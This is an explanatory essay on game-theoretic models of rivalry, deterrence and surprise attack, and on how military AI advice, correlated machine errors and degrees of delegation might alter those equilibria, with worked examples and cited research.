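# How machine judgement and machine error change the game theory of rivalry and war

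## What an equilibrium is and how a machine can upset it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists use it to study auctions and price wars. Strategists took it up in the 1950s and 1960s to think about nuclear weapons, and they still use much of the vocabulary of that time. The theory usually assumes that players can calculate without limit and make no mistakes. Governments have never been like this, because the people in them look only a few moves ahead, hesitate, misjudge one another and find it hard to bind themselves to a future action. Some of the restraint between rivals may have depended on these limits.

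Armed forces are now handing parts of this reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sorts current and likely uses into intelligence analysis, decision support, weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. These systems may remove some of the old human limits, but they also make mistakes of their own. Whether rivalry becomes safer or more dangerous depends on which equilibria relied on which limits.

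### The game of chicken

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies they choose from, and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan of what to do in each situation that can arise, and a payoff is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome. In chicken, two drivers race toward each other on a narrow road. Each wants the other to swerve, and both dread a crash. In the table, the first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's. The exact values are arbitrary.

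| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A goes straight | +1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. "A goes straight, B swerves" is one. If A swerved instead, A's payoff would drop from +1 to 0, and if B went straight, B's would drop from −1 to −1000. "A swerves, B goes straight" is another. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, since either could gain a point by going straight instead.

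There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random between swerving and going straight. Suppose B goes straight with probability *q*. A's average payoff is then −*q* for swerving and (1 − *q*) − 1000*q* for going straight. The two are equal when *q* is 1/1000, so each driver goes straight once in a thousand meetings and they crash once in a million.

Suppose B intends to yield but hands the wheel to a machine that fails to swerve with probability *e*. A's expected payoff is (1 − *e*) − 1000*e* from going straight and −*e* from swerving, so A prefers to go straight only while *e* is below 1/1000. Above that, A does better to swerve, and the equilibrium in which B yields disappears. An unreliable machine can therefore frighten a rival into giving way, though it can also kill both drivers. This is close to what strategists call brinkmanship, which is coercion by raising a shared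 risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. A's choice depends on the machine's failure rate in this one kind of meeting, not on its average accuracy over a million ordinary kilometres.

### Deterrence and the nuclear balance

Two nuclear powers in a crisis resemble the drivers, except that each can prepare beforehand so that the other never wants to go straight. Deterrence is preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs its gain. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1964) illustrated it with a claim by Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, that the United States could absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still destroy its targets in the Soviet Union. The ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack is called a second-strike capability. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for RAND in 1958, made clear that owning many bombs does not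 guarantee this capability, since an attacker may destroy them before they leave the ground.

A threat deters a rival only if the rival also believes that it will escape punishment by holding back. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) uses the term "reassurance" for convincing the rival of this.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. This is an equilibrium because waiting is the best reply to an opponent who is waiting and could retaliate. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that war remains possible in a stable situation, but only if somebody deliberately chooses it. Beliefs, as well as hardware, can upset this equilibrium. Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking enemy missile launchers can be destabilising merely by looking capable,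 and that a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that already works. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on new military technology, note that the classic idea of stability assumes rational leaders. Time pressure and overconfidence in new tools can make that assumption less reliable in a crisis.

The nuclear taboo is a different sort of restraint, a widely shared sense that using these weapons is wrong whatever the military result. No state has used one in war since 1945. The taboo changes the payoffs in the table, because a leader who shares it counts nuclear use as a loss even if no retaliation would follow. In one scenario from Geist and Lohn's workshops, Pakistan broke the taboo and successfully used tactical nuclear weapons to make India withdraw an invading force. Whether a machine's advice would reflect the taboo depends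 on how the machine was designed and trained.

### Right more often, and wrong in worse ways

A decision-maker's error profile is how often it errs, on which cases, how badly, and whether its errors coincide with those of others. Average accuracy measures only how often it errs. For example, an analyst might misread fifty radar tracks in a thousand, all of them harmless confusions that a second look clears up, while a machine misreads only five but mistakes one of them for a missile salvo. The machine makes a tenth as many errors, but it is not obvious which of the two a government should want on watch.

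How much a machine's mistake matters depends mostly on what the machine is used for. Horowitz contrasts a calculator that splits a restaurant bill with an algorithm that identifies missile launches. There is no large record of nuclear attacks, so the launch detector's builders must train it on simulated ones. A system can fail without any outward sign when conditions differ from those it was trained in. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the example of a targeting algorithm that works in one environment and then produces confident, wrong outputs in another.

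Machine mistakes can also be strange. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) observes that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, in clusters, and more when tired, and that they often admit they do not know. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, made errors that seemed scattered across subjects, and they stated those errors as confidently as correct answers. Checks that institutions designed for human mistakes may therefore miss them. This is a reasonable warning but not an established fact about machines, because the essay relies more on observation than measurement, describes the models of early 2025, and acknowledges that some of the oddities are human too. People also change their answers when a survey question is reworded, for example.

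Speed also removes the time in which somebody might notice a mistake. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One wargame cannot show how common this would be, and Horowitz suggests that faster detection of a launch could instead give a leader more time to think.

The best measurements are of correlated error, meaning mistakes that several systems make at the same time because they share data, design or inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models, the more their errors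 coincided, even across different companies and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters.

With a correlation of that size, averaging several forecasts does little to reduce error. If *n* forecasters have errors of equal variance and each pair of errors correlates at *ρ*, the error variance of their average forecast is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n* times that of a single forecast. Averaging the forecasts of three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 removes more than half of the variance, while averaging those of three models at 0.77 removes about 15%.

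There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Spiro's models are from an older generation and forecast much worse than the human crowd on the same questions, so they show shared error without superior judgement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any claim of excess agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one picks. If one wrong answer is far more tempting than the rest, even independent models will agree on it. Kim and colleagues' finding that accuracy and correlation rise together is more worrying for the future, but it comes from exam questions and the screening of job applications, which are quite different from military intelligence.

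The game of chicken shows why shared error matters. If each driver's machine wrongly goes straight once in a thousand meetings, independently of the other, the drivers crash once in a million meetings. If one fault affects both machines in the same meetings, they crash once in a thousand, even though each machine is as accurate as before. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) restates a related formal result from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judges would. But sharing a signal can also help, as when a traffic light prevents crashes by showing green to one driver and red to the other.

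Finally, an opponent can provoke errors by corrupting the data a system learns from or feeding its sensors false inputs. Some participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops, whom they call "Subversionists", saw this as the central issue and thought it could either raise or lower the risk of war. Tricking a rival's early-warning system might start a war, while tricking the system that hunts for one's missile launchers would protect the launchers and preserve one's second-strike capability.

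### Five human limits

An equilibrium between people may rest on any of the following limits. The claim that each one matters is an argument, and some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

1. Short foresight. Backward induction, solving a game by starting from its last move and reasoning back to the first, is beyond most people in a long game. Two rivals who would each gain by breaking a truce on its last day, hence on the day before, and so on back to the start, may keep it because neither reasons that far (models of players with bounded memory make the idea exact).
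2. Slow and hesitant response. In 1983 a Soviet watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported an alarm of incoming American missiles as a malfunction, and he was right.
3. Errors that differ from person to person. When one officer misreads a radar track, the officer at the next console may well read it correctly.
4. Poor knowledge of the rival. A state that cannot find the other side's missile submarines cannot plan to destroy them, so its ignorance protects the other's second strike.
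5. Weak means of binding oneself. A leader whose country already lies in ruins may gain nothing by retaliating, which gives the attacker a reason to doubt the threat beforehand.

Poor knowledge of a rival can support deterrence by keeping its submarines hidden. But it also hides private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not, and a wrong guess about that can lead to war. Lonergan therefore counts better inference about an adversary as a gain for deterrence, provided that the algorithms are reliable.

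Weak binding is an example of the commitment problem, the inability to make a promise or threat that one will still want to keep when the time comes. In the game of chicken, a driver can solve this crudely by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online journal of defence policy, considers the machine equivalent, a weapon that fires on provocation and that nobody can recall. Such a weapon would make the threat believable, but it would also take away everyone's choice to back down.

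### Three degrees of delegation

Delegation is letting a machine make a decision for a player, or settle it in practice. With machine advice, a decision-support system recommends an identification, a target or a course of action, and a human decides. With machine decision under a human veto, the system acts unless a person stops it in time. With machine decision alone, no person has a say once the system is running. Military writers often describe such degrees by whether the human is in, on or out of a "loop", which *Autonomous Weapon Systems* compares to the strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

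In practice the degrees of delegation overlap. An officer with automation bias follows a machine's advice even when the available evidence shows it is wrong, and so has delegated the decision whatever the regulations require. ARI claims that people with a veto end up rubber-stamping the machine's advice when they have less time to decide. Horowitz expects automation bias to be worst early in a technology's life, when enthusiasm exceeds performance, and to be followed by a period of too little trust. Too little trust can also do harm, if officers ignore a machine that has correctly identified a false alarm.

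How much a state delegates to machines is also a strategic choice. In the wargame that Wong and colleagues describe, players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Lonergan points out that a rival has less reason to feel reassured if it cannot tell whether anyone is able to call the machines off. Horowitz hypothesizes that states confident in their second-strike capability will mostly avoid the risk of automation, while those that feel vulnerable, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, will be more tempted to take it.

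### What each kind of evidence can establish

Machines have not yet decided a war between states, so all the evidence is indirect. A formal model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that any government satisfies them. Experiments can isolate a cause. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on crisis games run in early 2023 as a randomised trial, in which players with at least ten years in national security received differing information about a rival's use of AI. But nobody has to live through the simulated war, either in these games or in experiments where machines play. Case records of false alarms and accidents have real stakes, but they are few, they mostly involve older automation, and nobody can rerun the events with a different officer on duty. Observers of markets and armed forces that already delegate decisions to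 machines can see how people use these systems day to day. However, they mostly see trading and conventional combat, and applying their findings to a nuclear crisis requires further argument.

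## Models in which limited reasoning keeps cooperation going

In chicken, both players dread the crash. Many rivalries have no such brake. Two states might both be better off if neither secretly built a banned weapon, yet each would do better still by being the only one to build it. Game theorists study this temptation through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. (The name comes from a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other.)

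| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating. Limits on reasoning start to matter when the same two players meet repeatedly.

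### Why perfect reasoners defect from the first round

Suppose that A and B play exactly 100 rounds and both know this. Backward induction shows that they cannot sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a defection in later rounds. Both defect in round 100, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Both can foresee this in round 99, so neither has anything to lose by defecting then as well. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every round before it. The players therefore defect in all 100 rounds and finish with 100 points each, instead of the 300 each would have earned if both had always cooperated.

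This argument assumes that both players reason perfectly and know which round is the last. It also assumes that their perfect reasoning is common knowledge, which means that each player knows the other reasons perfectly, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. If A thought that cooperating in round 98 might lead B to cooperate in round 99, A could have a good reason to cooperate, and the argument would fail.

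People in experiments do not play this way. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found the theory disturbing because players in a very large number of experiments commonly cooperated for at least some time and earned more than perfect reasoners would. There are several explanations, which differ in what they imply about better reasoning.

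### Players who cannot count to the last round

The game theorist Abraham Neyman offered one explanation in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). He kept the assumption that players want as many points as possible, but limited the complexity of their strategies. In his model, each player chooses a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the rival's move determines the next state.

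A "trigger" machine, which cooperates until the rival defects and then defects for ever, needs only two states. If A uses one, B can gain only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in round 100. If B first defects in round 99, it gains 2 points in that round but loses 2 in the next, and defecting any earlier leaves it worse off. But B's machine needs 100 states to defect only in the last round. While A cooperates, B's machine receives the same input every round, so if it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same cooperative moves until the game ended. If both machines have at most 99 states, neither side can gain by switching from the trigger machine. In general, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) summarises Neyman's result, cooperation is an equilibrium if the machines have at least two states and fewer states than there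 are rounds.

The better-known strategy of tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move, also needs two states. With the payoffs in the table, however, it is easier to exploit, because it goes back to cooperating once the rival does. B can defect once near the middle of the game, cooperate while A punishes it for one round, use that punishment as a signal to start counting again, and then defect a second time in round 100. B loses one point overall from the first defection and gains two from the second. This plan takes 50 states, so in a game of 100 rounds tit-for-tat against itself is an equilibrium only if the machines have fewer than 50.

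Cooperation can survive even between machines able to count to the last round. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates his 1985 bound for a game of *T* rounds. For any whole number *k*, if the game is long enough and both machines have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average score is within 1/*k* of the 3 points earned by full cooperation. With *k* = 4, the machines can have as many as *T*^4 states and still average about 2.75 points or more. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published a broader version in 1994, and Neyman's survey broadens it further. In long games, both players can still average close to 3 points if the smaller machine's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, whatever the size of the larger machine.

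These equilibria sustain cooperation by making each machine remember something, which takes up the states it could otherwise use to plan a profitable betrayal. In *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, Yue and Mengrui compare Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's method to an exchange of business cards. The players open with a random series of moves that each has to remember, cooperate for a while, and then prove to each other that they still remember the series. If a player fails the test, the other defects for the rest of the game.

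Cooperation fails when the number of states in both machines is exponential in the number of rounds. Neyman's survey shows that the equilibria are then the same as those of players with no limits. For 100 rounds, 2^100 states (about 10^30) are certainly enough, since a machine of that size can have a separate state for every possible history of the rival's moves. A computer with *b* bits of memory has 2^*b* states, so it needs only 100 bits, the space taken by about thirteen characters of text. If the model is taken literally, even the cheapest computer is far too large for this kind of limit to protect cooperation, and so is a clerk with a notepad. The model may fit organisations better than brains or computers. A ministry may follow short rules because long ones are hard to agree on and carry out, and software could remove that difficulty, but this is conjecture.

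*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that this kind of cooperation depends on a pattern so complicated that it uses up the machine's capacity, and that the cooperation would collapse in the presence of noise. Rivals who watch each other by satellite and radar face plenty of noise. Neyman's theorem also shows only that limited players can cooperate, not that they will, because it covers many other outcomes, including all those in which both players do only slightly better than they would under permanent defection.

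### When thinking has a price

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let players use any program but charge them for running it. In their opening example, a player must say whether a large number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. In standard game theory, the player should work out the answer however large the number is. But if the computation costs more than the extra dollar a correct answer earns, declining is better.

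They apply the same idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with harsher punishments than in the table above. Mutual defection scores −3 and a lone cooperator scores −5. Later points count for less. A point in round *m* is worth *δ*^*m*, where *δ* is between 0.5 and 1. A program that uses memory loses *α* points. Tit-for-tat loses nothing because it needs only the rival's last move, which the game shows to each player. A player facing tit-for-tat would like to cooperate until the last round, *N*, and then defect, but counting the rounds takes memory. Defecting in round *N* gains 2 points, worth 2*δ*^*N* at the start. If *α* is at least that large and the game has more than two rounds, it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat.

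In a long game, even a tiny penalty for keeping track of the round number can sustain cooperation. With *δ* = 0.9, the penalty has to be at least 0.7 points in a game of 10 rounds but only about 0.00005 points in a game of 100. Reluctance to keep track might therefore explain why people cooperate in long games. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this by showing players a counter of the rounds remaining. If people then behaved differently, remembering the round number was probably a burden. A machine adviser would provide such a counter with very little effort, and if neither player faced a penalty for using memory, the backward induction argument would apply again.

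Most cooperation can survive if using memory lowers only one player's payoff. Halpern and Pass show that there is then an equilibrium in which that player uses tit-for-tat and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects, so both cooperate in all but one of the *N* rounds. This matters for states because rivals seldom adopt a technology at the same time. In this model, as in Neyman's theorem about unequal machines, one player's advantage in reasoning does not by itself end cooperation.

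### A small chance that the rival always reciprocates

Kreps and colleagues left the players' reasoning intact but made B unsure what kind of player A is. B believes there is a small probability *p* that A can play only tit-for-tat, and that A is otherwise an ordinary rational player. If a rational A ever departs from tit-for-tat, B learns the truth, and both then reason by backward induction and defect until the end. While many rounds remain, A therefore does better by pretending to be a reciprocator. B may be almost certain that A is pretending, but B would also lose by ending the pretence early.

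The paper proves that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on *p* and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs in the table above, its formula implies that the rational A is certain to play tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/*p* + 2 rounds remain. If *p* is 10%, that means until the last 62 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds defection is confined to a short stretch at the end. If *p* is 1%, it means until the last 602. These are guaranteed limits, which the paper notes are loose, so defection may begin much later.

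Cooperation does not require B to doubt that A is rational. Suppose B knows A is rational and A knows that B knows, but B is unsure whether A knows that. Kreps and colleagues show that the players still cooperate until near the end. Both see through the pretence but keep it up in case the other has not. Better intelligence about a rival therefore does not destroy cooperation as long as some doubt remains about what each side knows of the other's knowledge.

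However, only some kinds of doubt make cooperation possible. If B suspects only that A might prefer mutual cooperation to cheating, and nobody has any doubt about B, the players defect throughout. If each side has this suspicion about the other, cooperation becomes possible, but the players may still defect from the start. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and it appeared to predict behaviour well.

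How machines would change this depends on their reputation more than on their intelligence. A state might believe that its rival's system has a built-in rule to return cooperation for cooperation, and that belief could play the part of *p*. It would have the opposite effect if both sides were certain, and knew each other to be certain, that the systems simply maximised their own score. (Program equilibrium, in which players can read each other's code, is another route to cooperation.)

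### Mistakes that keep the game going

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested backward induction with a different game in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Two people took turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot of money, which ended the game, or to pass. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) gives the payoffs for the four-move version. The first player could take $0.40 and leave the other $0.10. Each pass doubled both amounts and gave the other player the choice. If nobody took the money, the first player received $6.40 and the second $1.60.

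At the last move of the four-move centipede game, the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, and so takes. Knowing this, the first player takes $1.60 at the third move rather than be left with $0.80. By the same reasoning, the first player should take $0.40 at the start, and perfect reasoners with common knowledge of each other's rationality would always do so. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, few people did. The rate was 7% in the four-move version and 1% in a six-move version, but 15% when the sums were larger. People may therefore show less restraint when more is at stake, which is a reason not to assume that governments would cooperate as readily as students playing for a few dollars.

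Passing can be a reasonable choice. A first player who passes and then takes at the third move gets $1.60 if the second player also passes, and $0.20 if not. On average, this beats taking $0.40 at once if the chance that the second player passes is above one in seven. McKelvey and Palfrey's explanation, which resembles that of Kreps and colleagues, is that selfish players will sometimes pass if players think there is a small chance that the other is an altruist. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede Game* (2026) stresses fairness instead.

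Another possibility is that people make mistakes and allow for the mistakes of others. In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey turned this into a general theory called quantal response equilibrium. Players usually choose better moves but sometimes choose worse ones, and they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. In its most common form, the probability that a player chooses move *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(*λu*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*λu*(*b*)).

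Here *u*(*a*) is the player's expected payoff from *a*, given how often the others err, and the sum runs over all available moves *b*. *λ* measures precision. When *λ* is zero, players choose at random. As *λ* grows without limit, the chance of taking at each move of the centipede game approaches 100%, as *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) shows for the four-move version.

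With *λ* = 1 and payoffs in dollars, the second player takes at the fourth move 83% of the time. The remaining 17% is enough to change the first player's calculation at the third move, because passing there now brings about $1.74 on average, compared with $1.60 for taking. A small chance of a mistake at the end thus makes it reasonable to continue earlier. Working back to the start for different values of *λ* gives these results:

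| Precision *λ* | Chance that the first player takes at once | Average total for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $1.50 |
| 1 | 30% | $2.09 |
| 2 | 24% | $1.60 |
| 5 | 49% | $0.83 |
| 10 | 85% | $0.58 |
| No limit | 100% | $0.50 |

Among the values of *λ* in the table, the two players' combined earnings are highest at *λ* = 1. Players who choose at random often end the game for no reason, so a little precision helps them. Above *λ* = 1, more precision lowers their combined earnings, although neither player could gain by being less precise alone. This model predicts that rivals would cooperate less if good machine advice raised *λ* for both of them and both knew it.

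Mistakes cannot fully explain why people pass, because no value of *λ* brings the first player's predicted chance of taking at once much below 24%, and the actual figure was 7%. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) adds that quantal response gives some probability even to obviously bad moves, which one might expect players to learn to avoid. People probably pass for several reasons, and machine advice might correct a miscalculation but leave a preference for fairness unchanged.

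### From the laboratory to states

Cleverer states need not cooperate less, because backward induction needs a known last round and most rivalries between states do not have one. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability *δ*, and that both players use the trigger strategy. Cooperating is then worth 3/(1 − *δ*) on average over the rest of the game. Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *δ* is one half or more. For tit-for-tat, which punishes more lightly, the threshold is two thirds. This equilibrium does not depend on limited reasoning, so strong reasoners can sustain it at least as well as weak ones, provided that they notice defections reliably.

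Players may not need an open-ended game to cooperate. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. Two governments could each have a good idea of when their rivalry will end and still cooperate, because neither is quite sure what the other believes.

The general result for games without a known end is the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the amount the other could hold it down to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above. Full cooperation qualifies, but so do much worse arrangements. For example, A might defect every second round while B always cooperates, with A threatening to defect permanently if B resists. A then averages 4 points and B averages 1.5,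 which B accepts because resisting would leave it with about 1. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

The folk theorem does not predict which of these equilibria the players will reach, and better reasoning does not determine it either. Machine advisers might help two rivals find a fair arrangement that neither had thought of, or they might help one side work out how much exploitation the other will tolerate. No theorem shows which is more likely. A language model trained on human writing may also play more like McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects than like the theory's perfect reasoner, and only experiments can show whether it does.

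Some dealings between states have a known end, such as a treaty's expiry date or the end of a leader's term, but the rivalry usually continues afterwards. A more dangerous case might arise if both governments came to believe that one of them would gain a decisive and permanent advantage by a certain date. The years before that date would then resemble a game with a known end. Machine forecasts could encourage such a belief, especially since models from different companies tend to make the same errors and could give both governments the same date, whether or not it was right. This scenario is speculative, but in it the unravelling argument would apply to states.

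Repeated games also leave out a surprise attack that destroys the rival's weapons, a move that matters a great deal in nuclear rivalry. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the victim of a defection can always retaliate in the next round. A successful surprise attack would remove that threat and let the attacker choose which round was the last.

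## Models of false alarms, surprise attack and the decision to delegate

The possibility of a surprise attack gives even peaceful governments a reason to strike, because one that waits too long may lose the weapons it would have used to reply. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who both want peace could still reason their way into war. (Thomas Schelling was an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and the paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*.)

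### The risk at which a side strikes first

Schelling (1980) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, each choose between waiting and striking. This table shows their losses, with A's listed first, so each side prefers a lower number.

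| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | *L*, *F* |
| A strikes | *F*, *L* | *M*, *M* |

If both sides wait, neither loses anything. A side loses *F* if it strikes first at a rival that waits, *L* if it waits while its rival strikes, and *M* if both strike at once. *L* is larger than *M* because a side that strikes destroys some of the weapons that would otherwise hit it. Both waiting is an equilibrium, and so is both striking, since a side that expects an attack loses less by striking than by waiting. In Chicken, by contrast, a driver who expects the other to go straight prefers to swerve.

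If A believes that B will strike with probability *p*, waiting costs A *pL* on average, and striking costs *pM* + (1 − *p*)*F*. A does at least as well by waiting when

*pL* ≤ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*F*,

which rearranges to

*p* ≤ *F* / (*F* + *L* − *M*).

Suppose *L* is 100 and *M* is 80. If *F* is 60, because B could still retaliate heavily after a first strike, the limit is 60/80, or 0.75, and A waits unless it thinks the probability of an attack is above that. If *F* is 10, because a first strike would destroy most of B's weapons, the limit is 10/30, or about 0.33, and A may strike even if it thinks B will probably wait.

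Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived an equivalent limit and called it the "critical risk". He wanted American planners to judge a new weapon partly by its effect on the Soviet Union's critical risk. His example was a plan to put fixed, unprotected missiles in Europe. The missiles would hardly reduce what the Soviet Union could gain from a surprise attack, because it could destroy them on the ground. But they would do a lot of damage if the United States struck first. The plan would therefore raise *L* for the Soviet Union and lower its critical risk, while also giving it more reason to expect an American attack. Ellsberg preferred missiles on submarines and other protected forces, which raise the rival's critical risk. If *L* were no higher than *M*, the limit would be 1, and a side would have no reason to strike first even if it were certain of an attack.

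### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling modelled whether mutual fear compounds, with A fearing B, B fearing A's fear, and so on. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war. Both sides know both chances. He found that the risk of war either stays at the level set by these chances or jumps to certainty, rather than growing gradually. With *F* at 10 and a chance of 20% on each side, both wait, because 20% is below the limit of 33% and each can see that the other has no reason to strike. If B's chance is 40%, A strikes. B foresees this and strikes too, however little it had to fear from A at the start.

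A side can therefore gain by making its own surprise attack less effective. Suppose that B has a 50% chance of attacking when it should not, A has none, and A's *F* is 10. A strikes, B expects this and strikes too, and each loses 80. If A visibly gave up enough of its capacity for surprise to raise its *F* to 60, it would wait, B would have no attack to fear, and A's average loss would fall to 50. Schelling compares the rivals to two distrustful business partners, each with a padlock on the joint vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. He likewise suggests that a rich state might pay to improve its rival's alert system.

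Fear does build up gradually if it makes a player more likely to attack by mistake. Nervousness could have this effect on the burglar, and Schelling shows that a warning system can have it on a government that never gets nervous. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. A government that thinks an attack is more likely will usually choose a more sensitive setting. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has more reason to fear an attack and makes its own system more sensitive too. For example, suppose that each side's chance of attacking by mistake in a crisis is 1% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 2%. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 10%. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising until one side reaches the critical risk and strikes.

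Both sides would be better off with less sensitive settings, but neither gains by being the only one to change. Schelling finds that two similar rivals who had to use identical systems would do best with no system, provided that a successful surprise attack would still leave the attacker worse off than peace. Rivals would struggle to enforce an agreement on how sensitive their systems should be, because sensitivity depends largely on the instructions given to operators, which the other side cannot inspect. The settings of a machine-learning system are presumably no easier to inspect. Machines that retuned themselves in response to each other would adjust faster, but Schelling's model gives no reason to think they would make larger adjustments.

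The direction of an error matters here as well. If the householder knows that the burglar may have wet ammunition, he has less reason to shoot first. A weapon that sometimes fails to fire when it should is therefore calming in this model, while one that sometimes fires when it should not is alarming. (A government that relies on the weapon for retaliation might see the first kind of failure differently.)

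### Doubts about motives and about perceptions

Schelling's players know each other's chances of a wrongful attack. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) instead models the decision to buy new weapons when each side is unsure what the other wants, and *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) applies the same reasoning to the decision to attack. A few governments would attack whatever they expected the rival to do. The next most warlike would not attack a peaceful rival, but they will not accept even a small risk of being attacked first, so they attack as well. This raises the risk for slightly more peaceful governments, which then attack too, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström call the result the Hobbesian trap.

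In a simplified version with invented numbers, *L* stays at 100 and each government bears an extra private loss *c* whenever it attacks, from conscience or domestic politics. Attacking a waiting rival brings a gain of 1 minus *c*, and attacking at the same time as the rival brings a loss of 80 plus *c*. A government therefore attacks if *c* is below 1 + 19*p*. Suppose *c* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 19.5. The 5% of governments with *c* below 1 attack in any case. Given a 5% risk of attack, those with *c* below about 2 attack too, which raises the share to 10%. A 10% risk raises it to 15%, and so on until every government attacks, although 95% of them would have preferred peace.

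Now let *c* range from 0 to 29. About 31% of governments have a *c* above 20, so they would not attack even if they were certain that the rival would. Their restraint stops the process early, with 10% of governments attacking. That is more than the 3.4% who would attack in any case, but far from certain war. The most reluctant governments therefore protect everyone else. This protection might disappear if states handed the decision to systems that weighed only military losses. That is an inference from the model, and it depends on what the systems' designers built them to weigh.

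Talking can help with this kind of fear. In the earlier paper, Baliga and Sjöström show that if the most aggressive governments are rare enough, an exchange of messages can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero, even though governments can lie and nothing enforces their promises. Fairly tough governments choose to sound tough because they care most about knowing what the rival will do next. Others sound peaceful, so the messages carry some information. But Baliga and Sjöström note that this result does not apply when the advantage of striking first is large, and that talk cannot fix a faulty warning system. During a missile alarm, a rival would deny having launched an attack whether or not it had.

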